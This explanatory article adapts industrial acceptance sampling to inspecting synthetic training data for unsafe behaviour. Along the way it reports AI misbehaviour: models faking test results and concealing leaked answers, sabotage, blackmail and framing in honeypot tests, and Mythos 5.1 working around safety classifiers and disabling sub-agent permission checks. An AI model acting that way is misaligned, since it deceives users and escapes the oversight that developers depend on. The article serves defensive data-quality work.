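# Acceptance sampling for filtering unsafe behaviour out of synthetic training data

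## Generated training data and the problem of inspecting it

Large language models are increasingly trained on text written by other language models. Developers have one model write answers, worked solutions or records of completed tasks. They then discard the pieces that look bad and train a second model on the rest. Many of the discarded pieces are wrong or badly formatted, but some show behaviour the second model should not learn, such as helping with a crime or faking a test result. Automatic checks miss some text of this kind, and nobody can read millions of texts by hand, so developers have to infer what is left in the batch from a sample.

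Manufacturers faced the same difficulty with telephone parts and ammunition. They developed acceptance sampling, a branch of industrial statistics used to calculate how many pieces of a batch to inspect, how many defective ones to tolerate among them, and how often a bad batch will still be accepted. Few researchers have applied it to model-generated training data.

### From teacher to student

Distillation means training a student model on data written by a teacher model. The teacher answers prompts such as exam questions, programming problems, or requests from a simulated user, often several times each. If a task requires action, the teacher works inside a software environment, and the data is the log of its commands and their results, called a transcript or trajectory. An item is one response or one full transcript.

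A filter then automatically checks every item and removes those it flags. Some filters are simple rules about format or length. Others run the code in an item to see whether it works, and many are language models with written grading instructions, called LLM judges. Developers then train the student on the remaining items, usually by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's text a more probable continuation of the prompt. Training treats each of these items as an example to imitate, including any bad ones the filter missed.

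Cost is the main reason for doing this. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on making such data more cheaply, attributes the shortage of good human-written examples to privacy constraints, the need for specialist knowledge and the price of annotation. It also warns that flawed samples can harm the student model. Generated data is also useful for safety work because a developer can request examples of situations that rarely arise naturally. Anthropic has used its Claude models to write tens of thousands of staged ethical dilemmas for this purpose.

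### What developers report

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) is a paper on teaching AI agents to give their sub-agents no more access than a task requires. The language model GLM-5.2 served as the teacher, generating 4,413 trajectories, and as the judge, checking whether each trajectory completed its task, stayed within its permissions, made real use of the written procedure behind the task and read naturally. It failed 1,542 trajectories and passed 2,871, about 65%. The failures included 129 trajectories with a violation involving protected files, the nearest thing in this data to unsafe behaviour. To test the judge, the researchers had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, assess 100 trajectories drawn at random from the full set. The two models agreed on 91% of the verdicts. This supports the choice of judge but doesn't establish its accuracy, because a violation that both models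 overlook counts as agreement and still enters the training set.

At a larger scale, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English model whose developers drew prompts from about twenty sources. The sources with reported counts total about 1.38 million prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and, for most sources, the answers, at three levels of reasoning effort. The developers first removed items in the wrong format, then items with questions about the model itself. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded its own output on a five-point scale for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only items with full marks on all five. For one source of 105,120 prompts, 74,612 items passed the filters at low effort and 95,585 at high effort, which are removal rates of 29% and 9%. None of the five grades measured safety. For the one source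 of safety-related instructions, the developers kept the original answers and had gpt-oss-120b write only the reasoning.

NVIDIA's pipeline is larger still. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company's report on the model of that name, lists 3.7 million mathematics samples and 3.5 million programming samples from several teacher models, compared with about 135,000 safety samples. A third of the safety samples are in English, and the rest are translations into six languages. To catch bad translations, NVIDIA translated each one back into English and dropped those that had drifted too far from the original, which removed 10 to 15% per language. Staff then manually reviewed the highest- and lowest-scoring translations. This check can confirm that the filter removes obvious failures, but it reveals little about the translations that scored just above the cut-off, where one would expect most of the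 mistakes to be.

Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, post-trained its Palmyra x6 model on data generated entirely by models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) lists three gates that the data must pass before training: structural rules such as caps on length and repetition, a model that verifies whether the task succeeded, and a panel of two judges that votes to keep, rewrite or remove each trajectory. Writer designed the gates for quality but also credits them with a safety benefit, because they remove looping or off-task behaviour. That benefit is probably limited, because looping is easy to spot, but a quality gate lets through a fluent, successful trajectory that conceals one bad act.

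Frontier laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources, and deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods, but gives no quantities for either.

### The behaviours at issue, and why they are rare

A defect is an item that shows the behaviour an inspection is meant to exclude, and a batch's defect rate is the share of its items that are defects. The most familiar defect is harmful compliance, in which a request for help with something dangerous is paired with an answer that gives that help. Safety training makes such answers less common but does not eliminate them. *GR-SAP* (2026), a paper on preserving safety training while a model learns new tasks, reports that safety-trained models still wrote some hazardous answers when used to generate data.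 The researchers used a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe text) to find these answers, then rewrote them as refusals. The student model trained on the resulting data was safer than one trained on data with the hazardous answers deleted.

Deception includes telling a user that a job is done when it isn't. Cheating on tests is common enough among coding agents that NVIDIA takes precautions against it. When NVIDIA trained one teacher model to repair software, it deleted each project's later history and blocked the commands that could download it, so that the agent couldn't copy the published repair. It also removes coding trajectories containing such commands from the data it trains on directly. Sabotage in code is a deliberate flaw in work that otherwise looks sound, which makes it the hardest of these behaviours for a reader to spot.

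Such items may be very scarce. The teacher has usually had safety training, and most prompts, such as algebra problems, give it no occasion to misbehave. Misbehaviour also appears to be rare in deployment. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions the model worked around safety classifiers or launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. A teacher that misbehaved at that rate would put fewer than 100 such items into a batch of a million. However, the 0.01% figure describes use rather than training data, and it counts only what the monitoring caught.

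Behaviour that is rare overall can still be common in particular situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, in honeypots, which are staged scenarios where an unethical act would serve the model's assigned goal. Across three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, using an LLM judge to exclude any in which the assistant committed the unethical act. The rate fell only to 15%. When they had the teacher write responses that reasoned more openly about ethics, and filtered those for the same behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Excluding the named defect was therefore not enough to make the data good, and inspecting for that defect alone does not show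 a developer whether the student will behave well.

### Where acceptance sampling came from

In the 1920s Harold Dodge, an engineer at AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, began to ask how many items in a delivery an inspector had to check. Harry Romig joined him, and the two worked out the answer at what became Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) promised "a definite barrier in the path of material of defective quality" at the least expense. Twelve years later they published the tables they had developed for use inside the company.

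*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines a lot as a collection of pieces from a common source that a producer offers for inspection at one time. The inspector draws a random sample from the lot and counts the defects. If the count stays within an allowed number, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece. The central idea, which Dodge and Romig date to 1924, is to fix a defect rate that the buyer regards as bad and the probability of accepting a lot with exactly that rate. They call this probability the consumer's risk.

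American industry was slow to take this up. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, only a dozen or so mass-production industries were routinely using statistical quality control by 1937. War procurement sped up adoption. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the usual example of bullets. They need testing because some may fail in battle, but testing uses them up, so only a sample can be tested. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed tables for the Army's Ordnance Department, built around an acceptable quality level, a defect rate low enough that lots should nearly always pass. Suppliers with higher defect rates faced tighter inspection and paid for the lots that were returned.

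After the war, these tables led to the military standard MIL-STD-105, which went through revisions A to E before the Defense Department cancelled it in 1995. Its civilian successors are still in force. Quality Magazine (2026) describes ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 as the active American standard. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the international standard ISO 2859-1, replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. The scope note for the new edition published by ISS (2026), the Serbian standards body, lists "data or records" among the things one may inspect, so the product need not be a physical object. But ISO intends the method for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and it is not obvious that a developer who keeps changing teachers and prompts produces such a series.

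Two of the conditions Dodge and Romig set in 1941 fit generated text badly. Their mathematics assumes that the inspector never misses a defect, but any LLM judge will miss some, as will most people reading long transcripts. They also caution that sampling may be unsuitable for a vitally important characteristic when it is feasible to inspect every piece.

### Filtering, accepting and auditing

Inspecting every item of text is feasible, but only in a limited way. NIST gives three reasons to sample: the test destroys the product, full inspection costs too much, or it takes too long. Reading a transcript doesn't destroy it, and a cheap model can grade millions of them. Careful judgement is still expensive, because it requires an expert or a strong model to spend a long time on each item. Developers therefore tend to run a cheap filter over everything and read only a few items carefully. As a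 result, the word "check" refers to three different jobs.

Filtering means judging every item and removing the flagged ones. This leaves a smaller dataset and requires no decision about the batch as a whole.

In lot acceptance, an inspector judges a random sample from a batch, and the result determines whether to train on the whole batch or reject it. The sample should usually come from data that has already been filtered, since those are the items the student will see. NIST stresses that the purpose is to make this decision, not to estimate the batch's quality. Before inspection begins, a sampling plan sets the sample size and the number of defects allowed in the sample.

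An audit tests the filter itself, measuring how often it passes a defective item and how often it flags a good one. This requires items whose true status is known. One way to get them is to label real data by hand. The team behind Apertus, an open model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, had volunteers label a representative subset of the data, then used the labels to compare several candidate classifiers before choosing one to filter the rest (*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026). The alternative is to plant defects. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) corrupted about 20% of their samples in known ways and counted how many their filters caught. With the two larger teachers they tested, the filters caught 82 to 90% of the answers that contradicted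 their source or strayed into the wrong subject, but only 24 to 42% of the samples with poor instructions. These defects affected quality rather than safety, but the results show that one filter can have very different miss rates for different defects.

The three jobs are easy to confuse because the same LLM judge can do all of them and each produces a percentage. If a filter flags 2% of a batch, the defect rate may not be 2%, because some flagged items are good and some unflagged items are bad. A clean sample of the filtered data doesn't show that the filter works well either, since the batch may have had few defects to begin with. The steps in the developers' pipelines above all filter or audit. None ends in a decision to reject a whole batch, which is the decision acceptance sampling is meant to support.

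### An example of a million items

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are defects. The developer does not know this defect rate of 0.1%. A filter examines every item. It passes 10% of the defects as good (its miss rate) and flags 1% of the good items as defects (its false alarm rate).

The figures are invented for illustration but are fairly close to reported ones. NVIDIA's mathematics data alone has more than three times as many items. The defect rate is ten times the upper limit Anthropic gave for the rate of acts its monitoring caught in Mythos 5.1. The 10% miss rate equals the best result Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained on the kinds of failure their filters handled well, so it may be too low for a subtle behaviour such as sabotage.

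Before counting defects, someone has to define a defect in text and decide whether a transcript of two hundred steps is one item or many. How many items must an inspector then read to reject a batch like this one with reasonable certainty? If 500 items turn up no defects, what can the developer conclude, and is there a faster way to find defects than random sampling? After filtering, how many defects remain, how many good items were thrown away, and how could anyone measure the remaining defects without already knowing where they are? Does a student trained on the defects that remain behave differently, and could it pick up a bad trait from a dataset in which every item is good? If that student becomes the next teacher, do the errors shrink or build up over successive rounds?

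## What counts as an item, a lot and a defect when the product is text

Text doesn't come in natural units as bullets do, so a developer can divide the same dataset into tokens, responses or transcripts. Two careful readers can also disagree about whether a passage is defective, whereas a test shows whether a bullet fires. The developer has to decide what counts as an item and a defect before calculating a sample size, because these choices can change the measured defect rate by a factor of thousands.

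### The item

In the 1999 edition of its sampling standard, ISO defines an item as "that which can be individually described and considered". *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the US Department of Defense's last revision of MIL-STD-105, uses the equivalent term "unit of product". This can be a single article, a pair, a set or a length, and it need not match the unit of purchase or shipment. Neither definition determines what counts as one item when the product is text.

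Suppose a lot holds 1,000 transcripts of a coding agent working on 50 prompts, with 20 attempts at each. Every transcript has 200 steps, and each step is one response of about 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In ten transcripts, the agent runs a single 20-token command that fakes a test result.

| Unit | Units in the lot | Bad units | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
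| Token | 20,000,000 | 200 | 0.001% |
| Response (one step) | 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Transcript | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| All attempts at one prompt, if the ten share a prompt | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| All attempts at one prompt, if the ten have different prompts | 50 | 10 | 20% |

All five rates describe the same ten commands, so a defect rate means little unless the developer also states the unit.

There is a case for treating the token, the smallest unit, as the item. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with two ways of filtering only the medical tokens: excluding them from what the model learns to predict, or both excluding them and replacing them with a placeholder. Token filtering suppressed medical ability as much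 as document filtering did, and it did less damage to the neighbouring subject, biology.

That is a good reason to remove small units, but a weaker reason to judge them in isolation. Rathi and Radford's classifier had to read the words on both sides of "virus" to tell medicine from computer security. Dishonesty depends on context even more, since "all tests pass" is a lie only if a test failed earlier. Removing a small unit can also leave the flaw's consequences behind. If a developer excludes only the faked command from training and keeps the other 199 steps, the student may still learn from a later step to announce a success that never happened.

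Treating each response as an item has a similar weakness. IISE's *Z94.16*, a glossary of quality terms for industrial engineers, notes that several imperfections can together make an item defective. An agent might open a file of passwords, compress a folder and upload an archive. Each step is ordinary, but together they may amount to theft. Only someone who reads the whole transcript would notice, so for agent data the transcript is usually the right item, even though it takes longer to read.

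A transcript can contain several flaws, and under the industrial standards inspectors can count either the flaws or the items that contain them. The Department of Defense calls each flaw a defect and a unit with at least one flaw a defective. If one cause is likely to produce several flaws in the same item, ISO tells inspectors to classify the item as good or bad. This suits transcripts, because an agent that fakes one test result may have to fake the next ones to keep its story consistent. Developers also tend to keep or discard transcripts whole. It is therefore more useful to count bad items than flaws, and "defect" is a convenient short name for a bad item.

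### The defect

ISO distinguishes a nonconformity, which fails a specified requirement, from a defect, which fails a requirement of intended use. With generated data, the specification is the judge's grading instructions, and the intended use is to train a student that behaves well. An item can be a nonconformity without being a defect, or the reverse. If the instructions forbid threats, the judge will flag a villain's dialogue in a short story. If they ask only for accuracy and fluency, the judge may pass an answer that helps with a crime.

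An inspector should judge the text exactly as the student model will receive it, because the same code can be helpful in one context and a defect in another. Suppose an instructor asks for a login page with a security hole to use as a class exercise, and the model writes it and points out the hole. That answer is helpful, although anyone who saw only the code would call it a defect. If the developer then shortens the prompts before training and cuts the sentence about the class, along with the model's explanation, the student model will see an ordinary request for a login page answered with vulnerable code. The example is now a defect, even though the code is unchanged.

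An item with a correct answer can also contain bad reasoning. Suppose a model finds the answer to a problem in a leaked file, decides to conceal this, and writes out a plausible derivation. The item will pass a check on the final answer. If the training data includes the reasoning, as it does for LLM-jp-4, the student learns to imitate the concealment, so the item counts as a defect. If the developer deletes the reasoning first, the remaining text may contain nothing objectionable. A student might still pick up a trait from data with no visible defect, but that is a separate problem.

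The hardest case is a cheating solution written under an instruction to cheat. The same solution would clearly be a defect without the instruction. Suppose the prompt is to make the tests pass by any means, and the model hard-codes the expected outputs and discloses this. A student trained on the item might learn to cheat only when told to, which the developer may accept, or it might learn that hard-coding is a normal way to pass tests. Whether the item is a defect depends on how the student generalises, which an inspector cannot determine by reading the item more closely.

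The industrial definition of a defect depends partly on context. ERA's *Defect*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces a 2015 ISO definition with a note that a provider's operating instructions can affect the intended use. A prompt can similarly affect the intended use of a response. But a buyer can read the instructions and understand where they apply, whereas a student model may carry the behaviour into situations the prompt doesn't cover.

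One could instead define a defect as any item that makes the student worse. This definition is closest to what developers care about, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their labels are only a proxy for an item's effect. Some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and some medical text has little influence. They also cite earlier research in which models that had seen more toxic text were better at recognising it and easier to train to respond well. Text that looks bad can therefore help a model. Kutasov and colleagues found roughly the converse, that transcripts without the named misbehaviour improved the student only modestly.

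An inspector can't apply this definition to a single item. That would require training the student with and without the item, and the difference made by one item in a million would probably be too small to measure. The difference could also depend on the rest of the dataset. Sampling needs a verdict on each item, so in practice a defect has to be defined by a written rule that inspectors apply to the text and its context. Developers can then train students on data that passes the rule and check whether they behave well. If they don't, developers should revise the rule and judge the sample again, because the defect rate under the old rule is a poor guide to the rate under the new one. Inspectors will still disagree or make mistakes on some items, which adds measurement error.

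### Critical, major and minor defects

Manufacturers rank defects by severity. The Department of Defense calls a defect critical if it is likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to prevent a major system such as a ship or missile from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product materially less usable. A minor defect has little effect on use.

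ISO labels its defect classes A, B and so on, and assigns the most serious class a very small acceptable quality level. The inspector generally draws one sample for all classes but applies a different limit to each. A lot might pass with five formatting faults in a sample of 500 responses but fail with a single faked test result. Adding classes makes a lot more likely to fail. A lot with a 95% chance of passing each of three independent checks has about an 86% chance of passing all three.

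The ranking of defects as minor, major or critical also works for text, but a defective transcript does its harm through the student model trained on it, whereas a faulty bullet endangers the person who fires it. A faked result in a toy exercise hurts nobody directly, yet it may teach the same behaviour as a faked result in a drug trial. The class should therefore depend more on the behaviour a student could learn than on the stakes in the example. On that basis, looping text is minor, an honest mistake in an answer is usually major, and concealed sabotage is critical.

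The industrial treatment of critical defects is harder to apply to text. ISO allows the responsible authority to require inspection of every item for critical defects, and to refuse the lot if one is found. *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military specification, makes both steps compulsory. Inspecting every item of text means relying on an automatic filter, and filters raise false alarms. In the example of a million items, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate flags 9,990 good items. If one flag were enough to refuse a lot, no lot of that size would pass. A more sensible rule is to remove whatever the filter flags, and to refuse the lot only when a careful inspector confirms a critical defect in a sample of what remains.

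The Department of Defense limits its tables to acceptable quality levels of 0.01% (100 defects per million items) or higher, so a developer who wants critical defects to be rarer than that needs a different plan. Unsafe behaviour also needs its own count, separate from other defects. The demerit charts that IISE describes combine the counts for different classes into one number, so a drop in formatting faults could offset a newly discovered act of sabotage.

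### The lot

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a lot as a quantity of product "accumulated under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes". ISO adds that the items should be of a single type and made at essentially the same time. For generated data, uniform conditions would mean one checkpoint of the teacher (a saved version of its parameters), one set of prompts, and the same system prompt, tools and generation settings.

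Changing one of these can make a large difference. For the same prompts, LLM-jp-4's filters removed about three times as many answers at low reasoning effort as at high effort. Those filters graded quality, but there is no obvious reason to expect unsafe behaviour to vary less. The 2026 edition of ISO's standard requires inspectors to treat each producer or process separately.

A random sample from a mixed lot gives a valid estimate of the overall defect rate, but that average can hide a bad source. Suppose one teacher writes 90,000 items with 9 defects, and another writes 10,000 items with 200 defects, a rate of 2%. The pooled defect rate is about 0.2%. An inspector who reads 600 random items from the pool, and accepts it only if none is defective, will accept it about 28% of the time. If the inspector instead splits the 600 items evenly between the two sources and applies the same rule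 to each, the bad source passes only about 0.2% of the time, while the good one passes about 97% of the time. Separate lots also let the developer keep the better teacher's 90,000 items, which rejecting the pool would discard.

Sampling each source in proportion to its size, as ISO prescribes for a lot with identifiable parts, hardly helps here. It includes every source in the sample but takes too few items from a small source to judge it on its own. Here it takes 540 items from the good source and 60 from the bad one, and those 60 contain no defects about 30% of the time.

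The Department of Defense notes that an inspection lot may differ from the lots used for production or shipment, so a developer can inspect data by source and then combine the accepted lots for training. Many of these lots will be one-offs, because the teacher or the prompts will have changed by the next run. ISO has a separate standard for isolated lots, including those assembled from several sources in varying quantities.

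### Items that share a prompt

Even within a uniform lot, related items can share a defect. If the test software for a prompt has a loophole, for example, many of twenty attempts at that prompt may exploit it. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) check human labels with a statistical model that assumes independent errors, so they advise inspecting whole sentences or images rather than the related labels inside them.

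Suppose an inspector picks 50 prompts at random from a very large lot and reads all k = 20 transcripts for each, 1,000 in total. Let r be the correlation between the verdicts on two transcripts from the same prompt. If r is 0, one verdict doesn't help predict another, and if r is 1, a prompt's transcripts are either all good or all defective. With a defect rate of 1% and r = 0.5, a transcript that shares a prompt with a known defect has about a 50% chance of being defective too.

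The design effect measures how much this correlation inflates the variance of the estimated defect rate. If a single verdict has variance v, the number of defects among k independent transcripts has variance kv. Correlation adds r × v for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the total to kv[1 + (k − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

With k = 20 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 transcripts therefore give as much information about the defect rate as about 95 independent ones (1,000 / 10.5). At a defect rate of 1%, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) rises from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The value of r here is only an illustration, and a developer would have to estimate it for each kind of behaviour and each set of prompts.

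The design effect correction applies when the inspector picks prompts and reads several transcripts for each. Inspectors may prefer this method because they have to understand each task only once. If the inspector instead picks individual transcripts at random from the whole lot, the usual formulas for that lot hold however closely its items resemble each other. A developer who reads every transcript from 50 prompts knows that lot's defect rate exactly, but has only 50 situations from which to predict the teacher's behaviour on new prompts.

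ISO's standard for isolated lots has separate tables for clustered flaws, but they cover several flaws within one item, and the adjustment is small. In one case, it raises the sample from 50 items to 53. The remedy for clustering across items is to read one transcript from each of 1,000 prompts. Then k and the design effect are both 1, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000.

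## Sampling plans and the operating characteristic curve

Statisticians write a sampling plan as (n, c), where n is the sample size and c is the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the lot to be accepted. If the sample is random and the inspector makes no mistakes, counting the possible samples is enough to calculate the probability of accepting a lot with any given defect rate.

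### The probability of acceptance

*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through a plan with n = 134 and c = 3 for a lot of N = 1,000 items. Let D be the number of defects in the lot. Every possible set of 134 items is equally likely to be the sample, so the probability of drawing exactly x defects is the share of those sets that contain x defects. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

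P(x) = C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

The numerator counts the ways to pick x of the D defects and fill the rest of the sample with good items. The denominator counts all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The inspector accepts the lot on finding any number of defects from 0 to c, so

P(accept) = P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c)

If 50 of the 1,000 items are defects, the four terms are 0.06%, 0.5%, 2.0% and 5.2%, and the plan accepts the lot about 8% of the time. If only 10 are defects, it accepts the lot about 97% of the time.

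When the sample is small compared with the lot, removing one item hardly changes what is left. Each draw then has nearly the same probability p of being a defect, and the simpler binomial distribution is a good approximation:

P(x) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

*Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives the usual rule for using the binomial formula, which is that n should be at most a tenth of N. A sample of 134 from 1,000 breaks the rule slightly, and the binomial formula gives the two acceptance probabilities as 95.4% and 9.3% instead of 96.6% and 7.8%. The binomial is also the right formula for questions about the teacher's long-run defect rate rather than one finished lot.

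The binomial formula doesn't include the lot size N, so a sample of 134 items gives almost the same protection for a lot of a million as for a lot of a thousand. Many people expect protection to depend on the fraction of the lot sampled. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* describes an old industrial habit of inspecting a fixed percentage of each lot and accepting the lot only if the sample had no defects. With a 10% sample, an inspector using this rule accepts a lot with 4% defects 81% of the time if it holds 50 items, 42% if it holds 200, and less than 2% if it holds 1,000.

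### The curve and the two risks

Repeating the calculation for other defect rates gives the operating characteristic (OC) curve of the plan, which shows the probability of acceptance at each defect rate. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories called such graphs "probability of acceptance curves". According to *Statistical Quality Control*, the present name came from the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories shortly before the Second World War. For N = 1,000, n = 134 and c = 3, the curve passes through these points:

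| Defect rate in the lot | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 96.6% |
| 2% | 72.5% |
| 3% | 41.2% |
| 4% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 7.8% |

The curve starts flat near 100%, falls steeply between defect rates of 1% and 4%, and then levels off towards zero. An ideal curve would drop vertically at the highest tolerable defect rate, but that would require inspecting every item without error. A larger sample makes the fall steeper. Inspectors who make mistakes flatten the curve, as Maisano and colleagues note, because they pass more bad lots and reject more good ones.

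The plan is designed around two points on the curve. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a defect rate the developer considers good enough, here 1%. The producer's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting a lot with that defect rate, here 3.4%. The tolerance limit (LTPD in the industrial tables) is a defect rate the developer considers bad, here 5%. The consumer's risk, β, is the probability of accepting a lot with that defect rate, here 7.8%. The conventional targets are at most 5% for α and 10% for β.

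In industry, the two risks fall on different companies, but a developer that generates its own training data bears both. A wrong rejection wastes the money spent generating the lot, and a wrong acceptance trains the student on the defects. If the defect is faked test results, a wrong acceptance may do much more harm than a wrong rejection, which is a reason to set β well below the conventional 10%.

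### Finding the smallest plan

A developer normally starts from the two defect rates and the two risks and looks for the plan. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes the requirements as a pair of equations in n and c and notes that they have no direct solution. A short search works instead. In the version that Klie and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. Start with c = 0.
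2. Find the largest n that still accepts a lot at the AQL with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Find the smallest n that accepts a lot at the tolerance limit with probability at most β.
4. If the n from step 3 is no larger than the n from step 2, use it with the current c.
5. Otherwise raise c by one and return to step 2.

For a lot of 1,000 with an AQL of 1%, a tolerance limit of 5%, α = 5% and β = 10%, the search gives:

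| c | Largest n that protects good lots | Smallest n that stops bad lots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 44 |
| 1 | 37 | 75 |
| 2 | 87 | 102 |
| 3 | 150 | 128 |

The search ends at c = 3 with a sample of 128 items, six fewer than in the textbook's plan. For a lot of a million items, the sample is 132 items and c is still 3.

In the first row, the inspector reads 44 items and accepts the lot only if none is a defect. This stops bad lots as reliably as reading 128, for about a third of the work, but it also rejects a lot at the AQL 36% of the time. A developer might accept that for a serious defect, since text is fairly cheap to regenerate. Frequent false alarms become a problem if they lead the team to ignore rejections.

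Unsafe behaviour is usually much rarer than 1%, and rarer defects require proportionally larger samples. To tell a defect rate of 0.01% from one of 0.05% with the same two risks, an inspector has to read about 13,400 items from a very large lot, roughly a hundred times as many as for rates of 1% and 5%.

### Double and sequential plans

If the first fifty items in a sample contain ten defects, there is little point in reading the rest. Double sampling therefore splits the inspection into two stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a double plan that closely matches the 134-item plan. The inspector reads 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is a defect, and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three defects, the inspector reads another 88 items and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most four defects in total. This plan accepts a lot with 1% defects about 98% of the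 time and a lot with 5% defects about 8% of the time.

The average sample number is the average number of items an inspector reads per lot. Here the inspector reads 88 items from every lot and another 88 if the lot needs the second stage. The probability of needing it is 21% at a defect rate of 1% and 29% at 5%, so the averages are about 106 and 113 items. The average peaks at about 132 items near a defect rate of 3%, and any single lot may take 176. The saving therefore depends on most lots being clearly good or clearly bad.

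Sequential sampling takes the idea further by requiring a decision after every item. It usually uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, course notes from Auburn University, dates the test's stopping limits to work by Wald and George Barnard in 1945 and 1946. After each item, the inspector updates the ratio of the probability of the verdicts so far in a bad lot to their probability in a good one. If the defect rate is 5% in a bad lot and 1% in a good one, rates the engineering website Accendo Reliability also uses in its example, each defect multiplies the ratio by 5 (0.05 / 0.01) and each good item multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95 / 0.99).

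The inspector rejects the lot when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, these limits are 18 and about 0.105. An unbroken run of 55 good items is enough to accept. Each defect multiplies the ratio by 5, which takes about 39 good items to cancel, so it postpones acceptance by 40 items. Two defects among the first nine items are enough to reject.

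The test needs an average of about 81 items for a lot at 1% and 58 for a lot at 5%, by Wald's approximations. The average rises to about 98 near 2.5%, where the evidence favours neither accepting nor rejecting the lot. There is no fixed limit on how many items any one lot may need, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the matching single-sampling plan and applying that plan's decision rule.

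The size of this saving depends on who inspects. A strong model can judge transcripts one at a time and stop as soon as the ratio crosses a limit. People reading long transcripts in parallel will have started many of them before that happens, so they save less. In either case the order must be random, because an inspector who starts with one prompt set or one teacher's output may stop before reaching the bad part.

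### Rectifying inspection

In Dodge and Romig's scheme, the inspector who checks the rest of a rejected lot also replaces its defects with good items. Statisticians call this rectifying inspection. Rejected lots therefore leave inspection clean, and accepted lots leave with whatever defects the sample did not include. If every incoming lot has defect rate p, the average outgoing quality, which is the long-run defect rate after inspection, is

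AOQ = P(accept) × p × (N − n) / N

*Attribute Sampling Plans* uses the example N = 2,000, n = 50 and c = 2. When incoming lots have 1% defects, the inspector accepts nearly all of them, and the outgoing defect rate is about 0.96%. When they have 10% defects, the inspector rejects and cleans most of them, so the outgoing rate is only about 1.1%. The outgoing rate peaks at about 2.7%, when the incoming rate is about 4.5%. This maximum is the average outgoing quality limit, which the long-run average cannot exceed however bad the incoming lots are.

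This guarantee requires more inspection as the incoming defect rate rises. At a rate of 4.5%, the inspector judges an average of about 815 of the 2,000 items in each lot, and at 10% about 1,780. The guarantee covers only the average across lots. An accepted lot that arrived with 4.5% defects still has nearly all of them.

Dodge and Romig published one set of tables for limiting the average defect rate after inspection and another, based on the tolerance limit, for limiting the risk on each lot. The standards body ASTM, which reproduces some of the tables, recommends the second set when each lot matters separately. Either set may suit training data. If a developer mixes a hundred lots into one training set, the average defect rate matters more, because the student trains on all the lots together. But if one lot holds all the examples of a particular skill, such as handling passwords, that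 lot's own defect rate matters more, because the student could learn bad behaviour in that setting from that lot alone.

### What rejection could mean for generated data

A developer can respond to a rejected lot by screening it again, generating it again or discarding it. Current tools mostly handle rejection item by item. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for generating and curating training data, retries responses that its software cannot parse. It records those that still fail, with their raw text, so that the developer can find out why. A similar record would be just as useful for a whole lot, since the developer may be able to trace the defects in a failed sample to the prompts or settings that caused them.

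Screening again is the equivalent of rectifying inspection, but it works only if the second screening is better than the first. The defects left in a filtered lot are the ones the filter missed, and the same filter may miss most of them again. A developer would need a stronger judge or a filter designed around the defects found in the sample. The guarantee about outgoing quality also fails, because it assumes that full inspection finds every defect.

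Regenerating the lot from the same teacher, with the same prompts and settings, gives about the same underlying defect rate. *Statistical Quality Control* illustrates the problem with a stable process that produces 4% defects in lots of 50. An inspector who reads five items from each lot and rejects the lot if any are defective will reject 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted lots will still contain 3.6% defects. The rejected lots are hardly worse, because most rejections were due to chance in the sample.

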